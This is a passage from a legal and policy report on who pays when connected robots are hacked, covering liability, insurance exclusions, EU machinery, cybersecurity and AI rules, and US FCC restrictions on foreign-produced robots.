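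A robot buyer would therefore benefit from keeping receipts. A warehouse that took its robots out of service after learning of the flaw and hired replacements for three weeks could use them to show what it had spent. Evidence that second-hand prices had fallen would also help. Owners of the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums could answer one objection in *Cahen*, because those attacks took place in people's homes. A commercial buyer may have a simpler claim for breach of contract, particularly if the contract promised a certain level of security.

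European buyers can't use the Product Liability Directive for this. Article 6 excludes damage to the defective product itself and purely economic loss, so they need sales law or a contract. This caution is partly justified, because companies would have more reason to silence researchers if every published vulnerability led to thousands of claims. But it also means a manufacturer may pay little for a dangerous flaw until someone gets hurt, so most of the pressure before then has to come from regulators.

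### What contracts can and can't move

The robot's sales contract might require the warehouse to install patches within 30 days and to reimburse the manufacturer for claims that result from a delay. The promise to reimburse, called an indemnity, helps the manufacturer because the right of recourse in Article 14 covers only companies that are liable under the Directive, and the warehouse normally isn't one. Without the indemnity, the manufacturer would depend on national law to recover anything from the warehouse.

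The indemnity doesn't affect the electrician's claim against the manufacturer, because Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. If he wins €300,000 from the manufacturer and the warehouse has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss. The Directive does not govern the warehouse's own liability for negligence, so national law determines whether the warehouse could make visitors sign a waiver. British law, for example, does not let a business exclude liability for injuries it negligently causes.

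Under Article 12(2), a robot manufacturer can agree not to recover its costs from a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software. This could keep a ten-person company in business after a serious accident. The electrician could still sue that company directly, because the agreement binds only the manufacturer.

### Insurance that excludes hackers

A company that loses in court may have no insurance that covers the damages. Cyber policies usually cover costs such as data restoration and lost business, but exclude bodily injury. General liability policies cover bodily injury but may exclude cyberattacks. A warehouse with both policies can therefore still be uninsured when a hacked robot injures an electrician.

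The London market's Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause, or CL380, excludes liability arising from the use of a computer or software "as a means for inflicting harm". Marine insurers introduced it in 2003, and insurers have since used it in other kinds of policy. A policy with this clause could cover the electrician's injury if a software fault had sent the robot into him, but not if an intruder had. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would look for evidence of an attack. The warehouse would be better off if the malfunction stayed unexplained, so it might be slow to look for the logs.

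In the United States, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, offers two versions of an exclusion for data-related liability. Only one keeps cover for some bodily injuries. How either would apply to a hijacked robot is debatable, since the exclusion was written mainly for lost or stolen data.

Regulators have mostly asked insurers for clarity. In 2017 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers to manage "silent" cyber risk, which arises when a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes cyber losses. Lloyd's of London later required policies in its market to state whether they covered such losses. The requirement helps the warehouse's manager see what the company has bought, but an insurer can comply by adding an exclusion. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that the new product liability law may leave businesses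 with gaps in their cover, and urges them to act now.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay an injured outsider first, even if an insured person caused the accident by failing to install a safety-critical update. The insurer can then recover the money from that insured person, and may refuse to compensate them for their own injuries. A similar rule for warehouse robots would get the electrician paid promptly without excusing the warehouse, but insurers would have to price a risk on which they have almost no data.

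### Charging whoever can prevent the attack most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost pay for it, which gives that party a reason to take any precaution worth its cost.

Suppose the manufacturer has sold 500 warehouses robots that lack a login, and attacks would cause an expected €600,000 of harm over the robots' lifetime. The manufacturer could add the login for €200,000, or each warehouse could protect itself with separate network equipment for €3,000, a total of €1.5 million. If the manufacturer is liable, it will spend €200,000 to avoid €600,000. If the warehouses are liable, each faces an expected loss of only €1,200 and has no financial reason to spend €3,000. Nobody fixes the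 flaw, and people get hurt even though adding the login would have cost less than the expected harm.

Before the 500 warehouses could pay the manufacturer to add the login, they would have to learn of the flaw, find each other and agree on how to share the bill. The electrician can't take part in the negotiation, because he doesn't know the robot exists until he arrives to repair the light.

The main objection is that the party able to prevent an attack most cheaply can change after the sale. During design, it is the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer has released a patch that must be installed on site, it may be the warehouse, which could install the patch with an hour's downtime, while the manufacturer would have to send a technician. When support ends, the cheapest precaution may be to isolate or scrap the robot, which only the warehouse can do. Always holding the manufacturer liable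 therefore gives the warehouse little reason to take these precautions, while holding the warehouse liable from the day of delivery lets the manufacturer escape liability for selling robots without logins.

Courts would also struggle to work out these costs years later. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). A court should ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That is nearly always the manufacturer when the software has a hidden flaw, but it is probably the warehouse if its manager received a patch nine months earlier, with a clear warning that strangers could control the robot, and never installed it.

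The Directive partly follows these changes by linking some of the manufacturer's liability to its control over updates. It is less precise about the warehouse, whose liability depends on national negligence law. The best arrangement is probably to let the electrician claim from the manufacturer whenever the robot was defective, and let the manufacturer recover a share from a warehouse that ignored a usable patch. Both companies would then have a reason to act, and the electrician would not have to work out which could have acted more cheaply. The manufacturer would need to show when it released the patch, what the warning said and whether the warehouse received it. A warehouse with a good reason for waiting, such as an earlier patch that had stopped its robots for two days, would need its own records.

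## What must a manufacturer do before and after selling a robot in Europe?

Three European Union laws impose duties on manufacturers from the design stage, long before a court could award compensation for an injury, and some of these duties continue for years after the sale. The Machinery Regulation covers physical dangers, including some that an attacker could cause. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most connected products. The AI Act covers risky uses of AI, but under a July 2026 amendment it will apply to robots mainly through requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

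The laws start to apply on different dates. Whether a law covers a robot sometimes depends on when the manufacturer sold that particular robot, and sometimes on when it first sold the model. Two identical humanoids may therefore come under different rules.

### Tampering and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, remove or reduce them through design, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration that the robot meets the law's health and safety requirements and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

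Two of the requirements deal with attackers. The first, "protection against corruption", covers altered software, data or signals. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the robot's safety depends on and protect them from accidental and deliberate changes. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, authorized or not.

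On the packing line, the arm would have to record the overnight change to its speed limit, which could help an investigator tell the attack from a scanner fault. But the Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to keep a copy of this record outside the robot.

The second requirement is that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". An attack that exploits a missing login is surely foreseeable, since researchers have published such flaws in several robots. It is less clear whether a manufacturer must foresee someone aiming a laser at a particular sensor. The clause covers only attacks that create a physical hazard, so it doesn't apply to an intruder who just watches through the cameras.

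The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the sale, which must stay available for five years after each upload. If a robot has "self-evolving" behaviour and can work with some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year.

Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request for them. The Regulation gives an injured person no right to see them, and a manufacturer might cite the word "exclusively" to resist disclosure in a compensation case. A year is also short, because someone recovering from a serious injury may take longer than that to sue.

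A self-evolving robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and must be correctable at all times. As with the Russian principles, the limit on tasks is harder to apply than the limit on movement, because a manufacturer could define the task as "general warehouse work", which would rule out very little.

### When an outsider must check the robot

For most robots, the manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment itself. It needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for similar safety systems built into a machine. The notified body may examine the design, check an individual machine or approve the manufacturer's quality system. If the safety system is built into the robot, the outside assessment covers only that system.

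If a humanoid has a conventional safety controller separate from its AI planner, the planner performs no safety function and the manufacturer can assess the whole robot without a notified body. If the arms stop only because a learning camera system has recognised a person, the manufacturer needs a notified body for the camera system. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety controller simple and separate from the AI, though it may seem backwards to require outside assessment of the camera system and not the planner, which is probably less predictable.

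The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a person detector trained in the laboratory and then frozen no longer evolves, and needs no outside assessment on that ground. A company that sells such a detector as a separate safety component may assess it without an outside body only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. Until they appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

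An integrator can take on the manufacturer's duties by making a substantial modification. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. For example, an integrator might speed up an arm so much that it needs an extra scanner and a redesigned safety control system. The manufacturer's own planned updates don't count as substantial modifications.

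A manufacturer that has reason to believe a robot it has sold doesn't meet the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the robot is dangerous. But the Regulation imposes no general duty to keep supplying security updates. If someone invents a new kind of attack four years after the sale, the manufacturer could argue that the robot met the requirements when it was sold and still does.

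### Secure design and years of support

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, mostly fills that gap. It covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Its obligations for manufacturers apply from 11 December 2027, except for the reporting duties, which started earlier.

The manufacturer must assess the robot's security risks, including risks to users' health and safety, and use the results throughout design, production and maintenance. The robot must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It also needs secure default settings, a way to receive security updates, and protection against unauthorised access and altered commands, where the risk assessment shows that these are relevant. A robot dog that strangers could steer without logging in would very likely fail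 these requirements.

The Act also covers cloud software that the manufacturer designed, or had someone design for it, if the robot would lose a function without it. This matters because Unitree, DJI and SharkNinja all made their mistakes on their servers. The Act doesn't treat a cloud service that another company developed independently as part of the robot. That probably excludes a model provider's service that runs a humanoid's planner on the provider's servers, although the manufacturer must still consider the connection in its risk assessment. A provider that sells a model as software to run on the robot is the manufacturer of a separate product and has its own duties under the Act.

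Robot manufacturers must take care when they add components made by others, including free software written by volunteers. When a manufacturer finds a flaw in such a component, it has to tell the component's maintainer, fix the flaw in its own robot, and share any fix it has developed. Other robots that use the same component could then benefit.

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. This period must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Five years may be too short for a warehouse robot that a buyer could reasonably expect to use for ten. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year support ends. It must also keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

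Manufacturers must also keep a list of the robot's software components, have a policy for receiving reports from researchers, and give users a contact point that isn't fully automated. They must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, release security updates separately from new features. The Act doesn't define "without delay" as a number of days, but SharkNinja's twenty weeks would be difficult to defend.

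Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products. Stricter procedures apply to certain "important" products, such as smart door locks, baby monitors and alarm systems, but a robot doesn't fall into this category merely because it contains a listed component. So most robots will probably reach the market without an outsider testing whether one robot's credential works on another. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

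A manufacturer that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act does not automatically satisfy the Machinery Regulation. According to the Act's preamble, work done to comply with one should help with the other, particularly on protection against corruption and on control systems, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap. A login may keep strangers out, for example, but the manufacturer must still show that the robot stops safely if its wireless connection fails.

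### Reports within hours and days

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary. They send these reports through a single platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

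In both cases, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it becomes aware of the problem. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or another protective measure becoming available. The final report on a severe incident is due within one month of the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it is slow to inform them, the national team can do so instead.

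A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher breaking into their own robot does not trigger the reporting deadline, however serious the flaw. The 2024 hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums would have been harder to classify. If the intruders only used old passwords, there may have been no vulnerability to report, but their control of the cameras and motors might have made it a severe incident. Manufacturers do not have to report an ordinary software fault under the Act, even if it injures someone, unless it also affects security.

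The reporting duty covers robots already on the market, including very old ones. The Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, is non-binding but likely to influence the authorities, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that, under this guidance, a manufacturer must keep reporting after a robot's support period ends, even though it no longer has to handle the robot's vulnerabilities. The duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, so it does not have to search its old products for problems.

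That limit is understandable, since some companies have decades of old products, but it means a manufacturer with poor monitoring may have little to report. Small companies must meet the 24-hour deadline but can't be fined for missing it.

### Robots outside one law or both

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-safety law, certified aviation products and marine equipment, all of which have their own rules. It also excludes spare parts identical to those they replace, products designed specifically to process classified information, and products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. The Act does not cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, though organisations that support its development for commercial use may have lighter duties.

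The Machinery Regulation has different exclusions, including weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes most household appliances, which other product-safety laws cover. A robot can therefore be covered by one law but not the other.

| Robot | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse humanoid | Covered | Covered |
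| Robot vacuum for the home | Generally excluded | Covered |
| Robot dog designed for the police | Excluded | Covered, unless exclusively for national security or defence |
| Robot sold as a medical device | Covers only risks that more specific EU law does not | Excluded |
| Robot designed exclusively for defence | Excluded | Excluded |

A humanoid for the home is harder to classify. A manufacturer might call it a household appliance, which the Regulation excludes, but the Regulation does not define that term, and the exclusion was written for much simpler machines. An authority could reasonably treat a 66-kilogram machine that walks and lifts things as machinery.

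### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component, and the law for that product requires an outside conformity assessment. For robots, this mostly means the learning safety systems that a notified body must assess under the Machinery Regulation. A humanoid's planner would probably not qualify in this way, because the manufacturer can assess the robot without a notified body.

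The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied its duties directly to systems that qualify. These duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping logs, and making the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The provider must also run a quality-management system, monitor the AI after the sale and report serious incidents.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, but only a few of its provisions, such as those on classification and real-world testing, apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The EU published the new regulation in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

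In place of the direct duties, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission makes under powers given by Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either body can block them. The acts must ensure that the "relevant requirements" of the AI Act "are reflected", including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

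After the change, the AI Act can still apply directly to some of what a robot does. It treats certain uses of AI, such as evaluating workers' performance, as high-risk whatever product they are in, and its direct duties for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. If a warehouse humanoid also scored the people working beside it, the scoring system could come under the Act directly even though the robot's safety system did not.

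### Double certification or a gap in protection?

Industry argues that without the change, a manufacturer would have to prove the same robot's safety twice. A learning camera system that stops a robot's arms would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation's requirements for safety functions and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The manufacturer would have had to use two sets of standards, and the AI Act's were late. The amendment's preamble acknowledges that the two laws might overlap and cites the need to simplify the rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

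"Double certification" is somewhat exaggerated, because manufacturers of Section A products didn't need two full certifications. The AI Act already required them to use the assessment procedure in their own sector's law and to include the AI requirements in it. The burden came more from overlapping documents and standards, and from the need for assessors qualified under both laws. These add real costs, especially for a small company.

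Critics mainly object that the amendment took machinery out of the direct duties before the replacement rules existed. According to the preamble, legislators set the August 2028 deadline for those rules to avoid "a legal gap", but if the Commission misses it, the old duties do not come back automatically.

The replacement could also be narrower. The Commission must add "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Some of this difference may not matter much for robots. A camera system that often failed to notice wheelchair users would be discriminatory but also dangerous, so a safety rule could deal with it. The list of provisions that the Commission must reflect also leaves out the AI Act's duty on organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. It omits the rule that a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers must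 agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That rule could have been very useful to a robot manufacturer that depends on another company's model.

The critics' argument is weaker on timing. The same amendment postponed the direct duties for AI in Section A products from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have applied to robots until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements for learning systems still start in January 2027. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers will be able to use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the new requirements.

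The move to Section B therefore seems defensible if the Commission's rules are clear and issued on time. A larger weakness, which predates the amendment, is that the high-risk requirements may not cover an ordinary humanoid's planner under either arrangement, even though the planner determines what the robot does.

### One humanoid model, sold in 2027 and 2028

A manufacturer sells the first unit of a new warehouse humanoid on 15 March 2027, a second on 15 March 2028 and a third on 15 September 2028, all with the same design. The humanoid's camera system keeps learning and stops the arms when someone comes close, so the manufacturer needs a notified body to assess it.

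| Duty | Unit sold in March 2027 | Unit sold in March 2028 | Unit sold in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from the start | Applies from the start | Applies from the start |
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Apply from the start | Apply from the start | Apply from the start |
| Secure design, vulnerability handling and support period under the Cyber Resilience Act | Only after a substantial modification on or after 11 December 2027 | Apply from the start | Apply from the start |
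| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | Not at the time of sale | Only if the Commission's rules apply early | Probably, unless the rules exempt existing models |

The Machinery Regulation will have applied for nearly two months when the first unit goes on sale, so the manufacturer can't rely on the 2006 directive. If it uploads new safety software to that unit on 1 October 2027, the log of that version must remain available until 1 October 2032. If the camera system records a safety-related decision on 1 June 2028, that record must be kept until 1 June 2029. Because the humanoid uses Wi-Fi, the first unit must also meet the EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which have applied since August 2025.

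The second unit gets much more protection because, according to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble (European Union, 2024), the requirements apply to each individual robot when it reaches the market, even if the manufacturer makes it in series. Launching the model nine months before the Act's main duties began therefore doesn't exempt the second unit. If buyers can expect to use the humanoid for five years or more, the manufacturer must support that unit until at least March 2033.

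The relevant date is when the manufacturer first supplied the unit for distribution or use, which may be before the customer bought it. If the manufacturer supplied a robot to an independent dealer in Germany in November 2027 and the dealer sold it to a warehouse in February 2028, the robot would count as a 2027 unit, although the buyer could easily assume that it came with the new protections.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 May 2028, the manufacturer learns that an intruder has taken control of one of its humanoids by exploiting a flaw present in both units sold by then. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch is ready on 20 May, the final vulnerability report is due by 3 June. If the attack also counts as a severe incident and the manufacturer sends the fuller notification of it on 11 May, the final incident report is due by 11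 June.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to fix the flaw in the 2028 unit but only to report it in the 2027 unit. The Machinery Regulation may still require a fix for the older robot, because a control system that lets a stranger drive the robot into someone probably never met the safety requirements. That reasoning would not apply to a flaw that only exposed the camera pictures, since it creates no physical hazard. In practice, the manufacturer would probably send the same patch to both robots, because leaving the older one vulnerable would save very little money.

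The AI requirements are the hardest part to plan for. The AI Act's grace period applies to a whole product model. If the manufacturer lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. But the Machinery Regulation normally requires each machine to meet the rules in force when it reaches the market. The Commission could include a similar grace period in its new rules, but the amendment doesn't require it to. The manufacturer therefore can't tell from the amendment alone whether the September unit will need changes.

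If the notified body's certificate for the camera system covers cybersecurity, the manufacturer may also need to renew the cybersecurity part before it sells the September unit. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, certificates that cover cybersecurity under other EU product laws generally remain valid only until 11 June 2028.

The first unit could still come fully under the Cyber Resilience Act later if it is substantially modified. In 2029 the manufacturer might offer an update that lets the humanoid carry loads up stairs. If the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee this use, the update would probably be a substantial modification. A patch that only closed a security hole would not be, but bundling the new feature with such a patch would not exempt the feature.

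Manufacturers have a reason to withhold new features from robots they sold before 11 December 2027, because adding them could commit the manufacturer to years of further support. A warehouse offered a discount on a dealer's stock from November 2027 should ask for a contract that includes the support period those robots otherwise lack.

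## Does restricting robots by country of origin make them more secure?

European rules apply to robots regardless of origin, but the United States has started to restrict them by where they come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei, but since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign products, starting with drones and consumer routers.

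Equipment on the list can't receive an FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. A new foreign-produced robot therefore can't enter the US market unless the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) approves it.

The White House convened a group of executive agencies, which sent their finding to the FCC on 27 July. Without assessing the robots itself, the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list them. The agencies cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of cyberattack. They wrote that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

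### Which robots the list covers

Under the FCC's definition, a covered robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its human operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection, according to Allen, Egan and colleagues' *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*. The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and most robot vacuums. In August the FCC added that warehouse vehicles may be covered even if they only follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

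The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, regulated medical devices, drones, underwater and rail vehicles, and connected cars. Some of these have their own rules, but the exclusions don't closely match how dangerous the machines are. The definition covers a three-kilogram vacuum cleaner but not the packing line's robot arm, even though an intruder who raised the arm's speed limit could break someone's shoulder.

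The list blocks only new authorisations, so shops can keep importing and selling models that already have one, and owners can keep using them. Authorisation applies to the model, whenever the unit was built. A robot built in 2027 may still be sold if the FCC authorised its model in 2025, but a robot already in a warehouse on 28 July may not be sold if its model had no authorisation. An old model with weak security can therefore stay on sale while the FCC refuses its better-protected successor.

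An FCC fact sheet (2026) confirms that the Covered List does not affect federal purchases. The Communications Act exempts devices for the federal government's own use from this kind of authorisation, so the list would not stop a federal agency from buying a new Chinese humanoid that a private warehouse could not buy.

### A robot with $20,000 of parts

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American Act, a law written for government purchasing. The manufacturer must make the robot in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

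Suppose a company in Ohio assembles a warehouse robot from $20,000 of components. Domestic components must make up more than $13,000 of that under the 65% threshold and more than $15,000 under the 75% threshold. If they cost $14,000, the same robot passes in 2028 and fails in 2029. The purchasing rule sets the threshold by delivery date, but the FCC authorises a model once, so it is unclear how the higher threshold would affect a model authorised in 2028 and still on sale in 2029.

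The calculation measures cost, not security. If the Ohio company's American suppliers raised the total price of the same parts to $18,500, the robot's total would be $24,500 and the domestic share about 75.5%. The robot would then pass in 2029 with the same weaknesses. A $30 foreign wireless module would make up only 0.15% of the original $20,000, even if an intruder could use it to take over the robot.

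Parts from allied countries don't help a robot pass either. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that the FCC adopted the ordinary Buy American test instead of the Pentagon's version, which gives credit for components from certain partner countries. A German gearbox therefore counts against the robot just as a Chinese one does. Sidley also points out that the test ignores where the robot was designed. The Ohio company could use a Chinese design and let a server in Shenzhen control its updates and still pass, while a German manufacturer with excellent security would fail.

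A manufacturer may be able to avoid the parts calculation. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the components test is waived for commercially available off-the-shelf products. If the waiver applies, the Ohio robot would pass in 2029 with $14,000 of domestic parts, or with none, as long as the company made it in the United States. But federal purchasing rules require off-the-shelf products to have substantial commercial sales, and a new model has none. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the waiver without asking the FCC.

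### Security updates until 2029

The listing nearly stopped security updates for robots already in use. Manufacturers normally make small changes to an authorised device through a procedure called a permissive change. Rules that took effect in December 2025 barred them from using it for equipment on the Covered List, and on 28 July the foreign robots that Americans already owned became covered equipment too. Without an exception, manufacturers could not lawfully have sent those robots even a patch that added a missing login.

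The FCC's engineering office waived the prohibition the same day. Under the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), robots authorised before the listing can receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include vulnerability patches and updates that keep a robot working with other systems. The waiver may not cover a new movement model that only makes the robot more capable.

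If the waiver lapsed, the restriction could leave an American warehouse that had bought a foreign humanoid in 2026 less secure by February 2029. Suppose a researcher then published a Bluetooth flaw like the one in the G1, and the manufacturer had a patch ready within a week. The manufacturer could send the patch to customers in Europe but not to the warehouse, which would have to isolate the robot, scrap it, or keep using it with a published flaw. The manufacturer could probably still correct mistakes on its own servers, since this wouldn't alter the device.

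The FCC seems to understand the problem. Its waivers allowing updates were first set to expire in January 2027 for drones and March 2027 for routers, but in May 2026 it extended both to 2029, Tom's Hardware reported. According to DroneDJ, the FCC's engineering office also intends to recommend making the waivers permanent. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reported in late October that permanent rules for older equipment were still pending. A complete halt to updates in 2029 therefore looks unlikely, but a buyer who expects to use a robot for ten years can't count on updates continuing.

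The waiver doesn't cover hardware. If a flaw can be fixed only with a new radio chip, the manufacturer needs separate permission to change the authorised model. In October the FCC granted Intel this permission for factory robots, the first for any robot, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

The waiver also does not require anyone to supply updates. In Europe, manufacturers will have to support new robots for years. In the United States, a foreign manufacturer that can no longer sell new models has less reason to support old ones, because it has fewer future customers to lose.

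### Asking the Department of War

A foreign manufacturer can apply for a Conditional Approval, which takes a particular robot or class of robots off the Covered List. Only the Department of War can grant one, and applications close on 1 January 2028. According to Allen and colleagues, the applicant must disclose, among other things, every owner with at least 5% of the equity, the origin of each component, and the company responsible for software updates. The applicant must also explain why it doesn't make the robot in the United States and provide a dated plan for making it there.

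Sidley reports that the plan must give figures for new jobs, factory space and investment, and that the company must then report its progress every quarter. A company that breaks the terms can lose its approval and be permanently barred from reapplying. Morrison Foerster considers an application "highly unlikely" to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China, even if the company promises to move production.

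Some of this information is useful for security, particularly who controls the updates. But the disclosures that Allen and colleagues list do not include an independent attempt to break into the robot. The Department can consider the risks of a specific product and may well test some robots itself, but a manufacturer could complete the paperwork without learning whether one robot's credential also gives access to another.

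The FCC granted the first approvals on 9 September 2026, for four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records further robot approvals in October and November and on 2 December. The FCC has not changed the basic restriction on robots since July. It listed power inverters on the same day as robots, but narrowed that restriction after three weeks.

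Products that the FCC has already authorised may still be restricted later. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a separate proposal to stop the import and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had already approved. Nothing similar applies to robots so far.

### The government's own robots

Congress has been working on limits for federal purchases that the Covered List does not cover. On 22 July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill whose section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), the section exempts regulated assistive medical devices and industrial robots permanently installed in controlled factories, and it would probably have a limited practical effect because the Pentagon already has other purchasing restrictions.

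Section 163 was not yet law in early December. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with the Senate armed services committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists no section on humanoids under procurement, where section 163 had been. This does not show that legislators dropped the provision, because they often move provisions to another part of a bill.

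Section 163 shares the name GUARD Act with a separate bipartisan bill introduced in June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the June bill would make national security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, urged Congress to pass it. Robbins (2026) also wanted public investment in supplies such as rare-earth magnets, since a ban alone does not create an American supplier.

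In the Senate, Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or operating most humanoid robots from Chinese companies. The bill was pending in June, according to the Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen on two battery-powered legs?* The article supports the bill but warns that other countries still make key motors and magnets more competitively.

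### What an origin rule can prevent

The best argument for the restriction is that a robot's manufacturer may be the threat. Ordinary security rules are written for manufacturers that want to keep intruders out. But a company that controls a robot's updates could add a harmful function after the robot had passed every test, and its government might compel it to. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Because testing cannot rule out a harmful update later, a government may reasonably prefer not to depend on that company at all.

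Some evidence suggests that manufacturers keep access to their robots that customers don't know about. In 2025, before disclosing their Bluetooth attack, Makris and Finisterre reported that Unitree's older Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service that anyone with the right key could use to control the robot. The security firm Alias Robotics reported that a G1 humanoid sent data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. These findings show that such access could be available to the Chinese state if it wanted it, but not that the state has used it.

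Surveillance is probably a more immediate danger than physical attack. A patrol robot in a power station films the corridors, maps the rooms and records who works there. A foreign intelligence service could use all of this without controlling the robot's movements, and the owner might never notice. A state that used robots to injure people would reveal its access the first time, so it would probably save that for a war.

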